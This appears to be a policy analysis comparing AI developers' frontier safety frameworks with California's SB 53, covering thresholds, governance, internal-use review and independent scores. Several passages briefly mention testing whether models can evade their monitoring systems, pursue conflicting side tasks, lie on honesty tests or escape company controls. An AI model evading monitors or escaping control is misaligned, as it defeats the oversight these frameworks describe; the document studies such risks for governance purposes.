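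A model reaches a checkpoint if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. It also reaches one if it can carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task while still doing the main task well. Meta then runs harder tests, including tests of whether the model can do research typical of a senior engineer at the company and whether it can recognise and evade the systems that monitor it.

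Meta argued in version 1.1 that the science of evaluation was too immature for definitive numerical measures, but it now gives several. For cybersecurity, a model stays in the lowest risk category if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges of every type, with ten attempts at each challenge. This threshold is sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge within ten attempts about 75% of the time. Meta treats a model that reaches 75% as high-risk, and will not deploy it, until it has been through more realistic tests.

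The examples for other risks are more permissive. If a model poses a high biological risk before safeguards, Meta's illustrative standard for external deployment is that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use adversarial attacks. A model could meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to one in five ordinary questions and three in five under attack. The 1 in 5 is not directly comparable to xAI's former 1 in 20 because the two companies use different questions.

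Meta and xAI chose the same honesty test, MASK. Meta's example limit is a score of at least 40% once a model has reached a loss-of-control checkpoint. If the score measures honesty, as "at least" implies, the model could lie in up to 60% of cases, so this limit is looser than the one xAI had. Meta combines it with a second test of misaligned behaviour and with other evidence, and says the figures may be revised.

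#### From "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations"

The change in Meta's log that looks worst is to its risk thresholds. The instruction for models in the critical category was "Stop development" and is now "Develop with Mitigations". For models in the high category, "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations".

Version 2 of Meta's framework changed the labels more than the rules. Under version 1.1, Meta could already resume work on a critical model after finding adequate safeguards, and staff were to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Version 2 still forbids deployment until safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. But it drops the automatic pause in development while Meta investigates a critical model. Instead, it allows development to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves more to judgment.

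Other edits make the framework stricter. Previously, a model reached the critical category only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster, meaning the disaster would not occur without that particular model. A model no more dangerous than a rival's could always stay out of the category. The main standard is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a disaster, which is close to the act's "materially contribute".

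Meta also changed its baseline. Version 1.1 counted only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, so each dangerous model on the market would have made the next one look less novel. Version 2 compares outcomes with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. SB 53 did not require this change, but it may be the most important one in the document because Meta often releases models after its rivals.

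#### Reports, staff and the Chief AI Officer

Meta now promises a "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of a frontier model. The report is to cover the risk assessment, test results, safeguards, reasons for deployment, and the access that outside evaluators had. SB 53 requires summaries of most of this. According to the National Law Review, the law requires developers to publish their transparency reports at or before deployment. Meta makes a vaguer promise to publish its report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment".

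A separate report on risks from internal use corresponds to the summaries that large frontier developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Meta commits to assessing these risks regularly and giving the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It will also send faster updates if its models' dangerous capabilities grow at an unprecedented rate, which the act doesn't require.

Under Meta's protocol, employees will be able to report breaches of the framework and catastrophic dangers confidentially or anonymously, receive updates on their reports, and be protected from retaliation. This closely follows the act's whistleblower provisions. But in April, three months after the corresponding duty took effect, Meta described the protocol as still in development. Its existing general whistleblower policy may have met some or all of the requirement.

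Every employee report goes to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also make the decisions that employees are most likely to report. Under version 1.1, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The Chief AI Officer now oversees all testing and safeguards, and must give the director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job.

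The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the companies' updated frameworks for sometimes not making clear who decides. Meta has named two officers but has not fully settled how they divide authority. One passage lets either of them approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta created that post in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, who also took charge of developing its most advanced models, so the person with the final say over safety was also responsible for getting models finished. SB 53 permits this because it leaves internal governance to the company.

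#### What goes beyond the act, and what falls short

Meta's definition of frontier AI is broader than California's. It includes a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if that model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models from other developers. The framework could therefore cover an efficient Muse model that falls below the act's compute threshold, though the state might not be able to enforce the framework for that model.

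Meta has also promised to publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave, and to test how well they follow it. It will make a preliminary assessment of catastrophic risk before trying a more capable model on a small share of its users. Neither commitment is on the statutory list.

In other places, version 2 does less than the list requires. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. Meta refers several times to industry best practice but names no such standard. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but Meta classes them as an "emerging" area and sets no thresholds, arguing that materials are harder for an attacker to get than knowledge. That may well be right, but to justify having no thresholds, Meta would have to argue that its models could not pose a catastrophic risk in this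 area.

The borrowed phrases make it likely that state law shaped the reporting duties, the compute threshold and the protections for staff. State law explains the new baseline, the model spec and most of the numerical tests less well. Meta was then replacing its Llama models with Muse under new leadership, and it had its own reasons to test more capable models more carefully. Meta also had to comply with the EU AI Act, although it had refused to sign the Code.

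### Microsoft's one-year update

In the change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, Microsoft explains the new version as a one-year update that followed the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and SB 53. An annual revision was due anyway, so the laws probably had more influence on what Microsoft changed than on whether it published a new version.

The largest addition to Microsoft's framework is two new risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three capabilities (weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy) and set thresholds for each. The new risks have no thresholds. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. SB 53 calls for a threshold for loss of control, so this leaves a gap. Harmful manipulation must have come from the EU Code.

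Under Microsoft's framework, any model that falls under the frontier rules in the EU, California or New York now gets an initial assessment of its general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. Strong results lead to deeper tests for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft repeats the initial assessment at least every six months.

The same assessment applies when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations. Both thresholds match the European Commission's guidelines on when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Because Microsoft builds many products on OpenAI's models, this may matter more to it than SB 53, which seems to count only the computing a company uses itself.

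Other passages closely match California's SB 53. Microsoft will publish material revisions within 30 days and, where applicable, disclose how far outside experts took part in its tests. It names the standards it follows, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework, and protects employees from retaliation if they raise concerns. If it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment, a commitment SB 53 doesn't require.

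The framework still has no procedure for risks from Microsoft's own use of its models. It describes tests at several stages of training and before deployment, but it defines loss of control in terms of a deployed model and doesn't explain how Microsoft would manage a model that evaded the company's controls while working internally. If Microsoft trains a model above the compute threshold, this will be the clearest omission from its framework.

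### Amazon and NVIDIA

Amazon is not known to have published a new or revised framework, although one may exist that went unnoticed. Its February 2025 document, a response to the Seoul commitments, sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Amazon committed to reviewing the document at least once a year and updating it as necessary, so the first review was due by February 2026 but did not have to result in a new version.

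Amazon's old document would satisfy much of SB 53's list of requirements. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team must report to the head of the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and review their effectiveness before deciding whether to launch. Amazon also describes its protection of model weights in much more detail than xAI does, including hardware security tokens for staff and a log of everyone who enters its data centres.

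The main weakness of Amazon's framework is that its safeguards depend on public deployment. Amazon promises not to deploy a dangerous model without them but has no procedure for extensive use of such a model inside the company. The framework also has no threshold for a model that evades human control. Its threshold for automated research comes closest, but a model reaches it only when it can replace human researchers entirely and produce models that pose severe risks.

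Amazon has given no public reason for leaving the framework unchanged. The simplest explanation is that it has not yet trained a model that the law covers, but that could change soon. Amazon is scaling back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). If the planned training run for that model is large enough, Amazon will need a compliant framework as soon as the run begins.

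NVIDIA comes closer to giving a reason. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the version of the company's framework that applied from August 2025, states that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". No later version is known.

That statement depends on NVIDIA's unusual definition of a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence. Under this definition, a company slightly behind the leaders could keep training enormous models without ever building a frontier model. SB 53 instead counts the operations used in training, so a model could qualify as a frontier model under California law but not under NVIDIA's definition.

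In 2026 NVIDIA announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI laboratories that will build what NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called "frontier open models". The first model will be the basis for the Nemotron 4 family. Whether NVIDIA needs a framework under SB 53 for these models depends on how much computing power the training uses and which coalition member does the training.

If it does, the existing document would need more than an edit. It assigns each model to one of five categories and gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

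risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The formula measures severity as the sum of duration and speed of onset, which leaves out the number of people harmed. A sudden, permanent injury to one person scores as high on severity as a sudden attack that kills thousands. This may suit a company that makes components for cars and robots, since its engineers have to compare many kinds of fault. But the formula can't identify a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, because that definition depends on the scale of the harm. Simkin and colleagues also don't include loss of control in their list of hazards for frontier models.

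### The ten items, company by company

In the table, "before" means that the company's last framework before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 already covered the item. For xAI, that framework is the August 2025 version, because xAI wrote the December version to comply with the act. "In 2026 text" means that Microsoft covers the item now, but its change log doesn't show when the item was added. An entry shows that a document covers the item, however briefly, and a court might find some of the shorter passages inadequate. Amazon and NVIDIA have only their 2025 documents, and gaps in these are breaches only if the law covers the company.

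| SB 53 item | xAI | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | Added December 2025 | Still missing, apart from general references to industry practice | In 2026 text | Partly before | Partly before |
| 2. Thresholds | Two numbers before; removed June 2026 | Before; loss of control and numbers added; nuclear still missing | Before for three risks; still missing for loss of control | Before for three risks; still missing for loss of control | Still missing |
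| 3. Mitigations | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Partly before; explicit reviews added December 2025 | Before; named decision-makers added | Before for release; still missing for internal use | Before for release; still missing for internal use | Before for release |
| 5. Third parties | Before; removed June 2026 | Before; reporting on their access added | In 2026 text | Before | Not established |
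| 6. Updating | Partly before; triggers added December 2025 | Partly before; yearly review and rules for modified models added | Before; new schedule and rule for fine-tuned models added | Before | Before |
| 7. Model weights | Before; specific practices added December 2025 | Before | Before | Before | Not established |
| 8. Incidents | Partly before; monitoring added December 2025 | Added | In 2026 text | Before, briefly | Not established |
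| 9. Governance | Before; audits added December 2025 | Before; named officers added | Before | Before | Before |
| 10. Internal use | Added December 2025; explicit review removed June 2026 | Partly before; risk reports added | Still missing | Still missing | Not established |

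## Late adopters' frameworks beside those of the early adopters

In late 2026 the early adopters' frameworks are still more detailed than most late adopters' on dangerous capabilities and on models used inside the company, but they aren't ahead on every point. Meta names the officers who approve a release, and Google DeepMind doesn't. Microsoft promises to pause work on a model it can't make safe, while Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have also split their commitments between a document written to comply with the law and a voluntary one, and some of their strongest promises appear only in the voluntary one, as far as can be seen.

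### The early adopters' frameworks today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of AI research. For each, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to use whatever its rivals do and, separately, those Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

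OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and no later version is known. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that staff could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model.

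Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

### Six questions for each company

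The table uses the newest known text from each company. Amazon's dates from February 2025, and two of xAI's entries come from its December 2025 version.

| Developer | What triggers a safeguard | What must then happen | Who decides | Is internal use assessed? | Do outsiders review? | What evidence is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Judgment that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Keep set protections; explain the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust | Yes, for the riskiest models | Required in narrow cases; procedures checked about yearly | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
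| OpenAI | Tests and expert judgment against capability tiers | No deployment until risk is acceptable | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "In some cases" | Optional | System cards and model reports |
| Google DeepMind | Tests and expert judgment against capability levels | No general release until risk is acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" | Yes, for high-risk uses | "As needed" | None promised in the framework |
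| Meta | Test scores and expert judgment | No deployment until risk is moderate or lower | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, regularly | Meta reports what access they had | Preparedness report with each frontier release |
| Microsoft | Capability levels from low to critical | Pause if the risk can't be reduced enough | Executive officers or their delegates | No procedure | Microsoft reports how far they took part | Evaluations and risk level |
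| Amazon | Capability thresholds | No public deployment without safeguards | Senior leaders | No procedure | Some involvement | Evaluation information at launch |
| xAI | Risk tiers, with no public figures | Proceed only if risk is acceptable | Unnamed "risk owners" (December) | No explicit review | None described | Test results optional (December) |

NVIDIA is not in the table because its framework has no capability thresholds, which leaves several of the questions without a definite answer.

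The two groups differ most on internal use, where a model could do damage before any customer has access. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses far more risk of sabotage or runaway research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Google DeepMind requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant capability level. It doesn't require the same process to guard against misuse by its own staff, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. Meta is the only late adopter in the table with a comparable process.

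The early adopters have much less of an advantage over late adopters in who can refuse a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgment on each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. Otherwise, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, has a final say on safety, much like Meta's Chief AI Officer.

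Google gives less information than Meta does. A GovAI researcher complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Anthropic stands out for the number of people who could notice and report a bad decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, although SB 53 does not require a company to show employees its full risk analysis. Staff can report breaches anonymously to more than one recipient, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

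Outside review is weak in both groups. Anthropic must get a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review at other times. OpenAI "may" consult outsiders, and Google involves them where it sees a need. No developer in the table lets an outside evaluator stop a release.

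### One biological risk under each framework

Suppose a developer has trained a model that, without safeguards, could significantly help a biology graduate make and release a known pathogen.

Under Anthropic's policy, this model crosses the threshold for known weapons, so the company must maintain protections at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) set. These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

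Anthropic's higher threshold covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models against well-resourced attackers, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own part, Anthropic promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

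OpenAI would class the biology graduate's model as High and withhold it until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Google DeepMind would classify it by the scale of the likely harm. Severe harm would put the model at the critical level, which requires a safety case and comes with a recommendation for stronger security. Significant harm would put it at the tracked level, which calls for a lighter response. The GovAI researcher notes that Google doesn't explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm.

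Microsoft's definition is at least as clear. In the text that METR collected in 2025, a model is rated High if it gives someone with a scientific education meaningful help with a known threat, so the example model would qualify. Microsoft reserves its Critical level for models that significantly lower the barriers for people with little skill or that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Two smaller late adopters wrote similar thresholds. G42's covers a model that helps a person with only introductory biology develop a weapon, and Magic's covers one that lets a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent.

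Meta would probably rate the example model as high-risk and could not deploy it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Amazon would have to add safeguards before a public launch if the model crossed Amazon's weapons threshold. xAI would have to decide that the risk was acceptable, but its public framework doesn't make clear what capability would concern the company.

Apart from xAI and NVIDIA, the large late adopters describe biological danger in much the same terms as the early adopters. Several also promise more firmly than Anthropic to hold back a model whose safeguards prove inadequate. In that case, Anthropic would have to describe the danger and justify its decision, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

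All of these definitions are harder to apply than to write. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

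When Anthropic and OpenAI can't rule out that a model is over the threshold, they treat it as if it is. This practice may matter more than the wording of the threshold. A late adopter that copied only the threshold could run the same tests, get the same unclear result and release the model without extra safeguards.

### What a model can do, and how often it answers

xAI's earlier frameworks approached biological risk differently. Its criterion, which it removed in June 2026, was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how often the model answers. A capability threshold measures how much help the answers would give.

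Take two models that each answer 4% of restricted questions. The first knows little more than a textbook, so only 1% of its answers would be of real use to an attacker. The second can coach a novice through difficult laboratory work, and 60% of its answers would be useful. After 10,000 attempts, each model has given 400 answers:

first model: 400 × 0.01 = 4 useful answers

second model: 400 × 0.60 = 240 useful answers

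Both models meet xAI's former criterion by the same margin, although the second gives attackers sixty times as much useful help. A capability threshold would single out the second model and require stronger safeguards for it. By contrast, the first model would fail xAI's criterion if it answered 10% of the questions, even though its answers would still be almost useless to an attacker.

An answer rate is also of little use for predicting what would happen if somebody stole the model. Google DeepMind explains that someone with the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Without them, the model would still have the knowledge and would no longer refuse to share it. A developer that measures only refusals therefore has no direct way to decide how strongly to protect the weights.

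Capability thresholds don't show whether safeguards work. xAI's pass mark applied to the model with its safeguards in place, and an outsider with access to the test questions could have checked the result. The early adopters publish no equivalent pass mark for biological safeguards. OpenAI and Google require the remaining risk to be acceptable, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

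Meta now comes closest to using both measures. It assesses what a model could help an attacker do, then gives example refusal rates that the model should reach with safeguards in place. Those rates are lenient, but this approach is sounder than using a refusal rate alone and easier to check than a promise to reach an acceptable level of risk.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its voluntary framework. Google DeepMind does not appear to have done so.

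Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage and loss of control. It is broader in one respect than the company's voluntary policy, which no longer has categories for cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons. The two documents also define catastrophe differently. Anthropic explains that the voluntary policy concerns harms as extreme as threats to human existence, and that SB 53's much lower threshold is left to the company's legal documents.

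The voluntary policy is where Anthropic commits to the following:

- publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap;
- having outsiders review certain Risk Reports, and having a third party check its procedures about once a year;
- getting approval from the board and the trust when it relies on a comparison with rivals;
- delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, until it can make a strong argument that they are safe.

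None of these appears in Anthropic's public description of its compliance framework. Anthropic says the Roadmap in particular gives the public "much more detail than is required under existing legislation".

Anthropic's board can change the voluntary policy after consulting the trust. The company promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect, which is faster than the 30 days SB 53 allows, but no regulator enforces that promise. If Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary safeguards when it wasn't, the state could argue under SB 53 that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but openly withdrawing a safeguard would not break that rule.

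OpenAI (2026) announced its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, so an earlier document presumably served as its framework until then. The new document, which shares its title with Microsoft's, is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI gives the EU AI Office.

| | OpenAI's legal document | OpenAI's voluntary framework |
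|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those the Californian and EU laws cover | Doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds |
| Help for novices with known biological threats | "Tier 2" | "High", in the same words |
| Harmful manipulation | Included, with tests still exploratory | Not a tracked category |
| Model at the highest danger level, still in development | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable | Needs safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
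| Who approves deployment | Refers readers to the voluntary framework | Leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee |

The two documents treat models in development differently, which could matter a great deal. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI announced, under its voluntary framework, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. That framework explicitly requires safeguards at that point. The legal document applies mainly to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight. If OpenAI deleted the promise about development from its voluntary framework, the legal document would give California little to enforce in its place.

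OpenAI also describes the legal harm threshold slightly too narrowly. It gives more than 50 fatalities as an example of severe harm, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody would meet the statutory figure without matching OpenAI's example. OpenAI introduces the example with "including", though, so it could still treat such an attack as severe.

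Because Google kept one document, its whole framework is probably subject to SB 53's duty to comply. The GovAI researcher tentatively welcomes this and considers the split at the other two companies unnecessary. A single document makes promises harder to abandon, but it also gives Google's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A prosecutor would find it difficult to use phrases such as "the appropriate governance function".

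If the framework is Google's only one, it also covers some of California's ten items thinly. Google refers to industry practice and RAND's security levels but not to NIST's risk management framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Google also mentions detecting and responding to incidents but doesn't set out a procedure. xAI's hurried December update was more explicit about both standards and incident response than the current framework from Google, an early adopter.

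### Whether the leaders moved toward the legal minimum

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, after the first four changes in this table and before the rest.

| Date | Framework | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Added misalignment during internal use; removed persuasion; allowed for rivals' weaker safeguards | Mixed |
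| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | Weaker |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation | Stronger |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped the pause commitment and the fixed safeguards for future models; added Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Weaker on halting, stronger on disclosure |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added tracked levels; raised recommended security for misuse risks | Stronger |
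| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Let the trust request external reviews and approve reviewers | Stronger |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Gave fully unredacted reports to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

The most important change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, but version 3.0 removed that language. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that the removal makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted much more scrutiny than publishing a worrying Risk Report.

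The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. An escape clause in a footnote to the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They also accept that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

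SB 53 doesn't require a company to stop work on a dangerous model either, so Anthropic has moved to the legal minimum on this question. In doing so, it gave up the kind of promise that the law was least able to replace. It still publishes much more than the law requires, and it kept its existing protections against biological misuse. Google mostly strengthened its framework. OpenAI strengthened some parts of its framework and weakened others, and it still promises to withhold models whose risks it hasn't reduced enough. The early adopters therefore haven't generally retreated to the legal minimum.

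### Competition or the law

Judging by the dates, competition was probably the main cause of the weakening. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, more than five months before SB 53 was signed. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had already broadened its own escape clause in October 2024. The clause had applied only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund recount, but the new version applied if a rival was merely about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

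Early adopters gave technical reasons for some of the cuts to their frameworks, and these reasons didn't involve a legal duty. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, saying that attackers were more likely to get around a model's refusals than to steal its weights. OpenAI removed persuasion, saying that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. TheZvi rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

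Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it could not meet the highest safeguards alone. On this account, the law required too little of everyone else. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for stronger rules.

Anthropic also made its cuts in the voluntary policy, not in the document that SB 53 makes binding, which is evidence against legal risk as the motive. But the law may have indirectly made the cuts easier. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, about two months before it rewrote the voluntary policy. Having a separate document for California let it make large changes to the older one at less legal risk.

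The law is a more convincing explanation for some of the additions. Google's April 2026 text refers to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", a phrase that also appears in OpenAI's legal document. The shared wording suggests a common legal source, most likely the EU Code. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same kind of information as the summaries that SB 53 and the Code require. But CSIS found that legislators borrowed from industry practice, so the laws and the frameworks would resemble each other somewhat anyway.

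Competition also makes the leaders' standards depend on those of the companies behind them. When Google DeepMind decides whether it can release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider whether similar public models have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Suppose attackers always choose the public model that gives them the best chance of success. If a rival's model gives them an 8% chance and Google's would give them 7%, Google's release adds no risk. If the rival improved its safeguards and cut that chance to 2%, the same Google model would raise the attackers' best chance by five percentage points, and Google would have to do more to justify releasing it.

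Anthropic has a similar but more formal condition. It promises to match its competitors' overall protection, and to delay its own models if necessary, once it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. A model is highly capable if it can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A single competitor with such a model and poor safeguards, whether it adopted a framework late or never, would keep this commitment from taking effect. Separately, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any single rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a release.

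A legal minimum could therefore strengthen the leaders' safeguards by improving those of the laggards. SB 53 is too weak to do this reliably, because a company can comply without making a strong argument that its models are safe.

Weaker promises can also spread. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to lower their commitments without offering more transparency in return. Six weeks after that rewrite, Meta dropped the automatic pause in development for models in its critical category. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced Meta, but Meta was rewriting its whole framework, had probably started before February, and made other parts stricter. Microsoft is not known to have weakened its commitment. METR found conditions for halting development in Microsoft's 2025 framework, and the 2026 update still promises a pause.

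## What independent scorers found

Two groups have graded safety frameworks in enough detail to compare companies. Both scored the late adopters' frameworks lower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but neither graded the framework xAI wrote to comply with SB 53. Their scores are therefore better evidence of the state of frameworks before the law than of the law's effects.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

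Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies that had kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most harm it will accept from each kind of risk, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

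A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. "We may" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Identification:** finding risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and working out how they could lead to harm.
- **Analysis:** setting limits on acceptable risk and turning them into thresholds that staff can measure.
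- **Treatment:** choosing safeguards, testing them and monitoring whether they keep working.
- **Governance:** deciding who approves a model, who can challenge the decision and who audits the process.

| Company | Group | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Early | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
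| G42 | Late | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Late | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Early | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Late | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Late | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Late | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Late | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Late | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Late | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
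| Cohere | Late | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The early adopters average 29% and the late adopters 16%. Google DeepMind is an exception, scoring below both G42 and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Google relies heavily on discretionary phrases, while Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and to monitoring models after release.

G42's third place deserves some caution because, as the researchers disclose, SaferAI helped write the company's framework. The ranking also depends on governance making up a quarter of the score. If governance were excluded and the other three groups counted equally, G42 would fall to 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23%, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33% to 29%.

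All the scores look very low, partly because the researchers chose an aspirational benchmark based on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. The total also doesn't measure legal compliance. NVIDIA and xAI both score 16%, although NVIDIA's framework lacks the capability thresholds that SB 53 requires, while xAI's had two numerical limits.

### What combining the best practices would achieve

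Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best current framework on each criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median score and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's.

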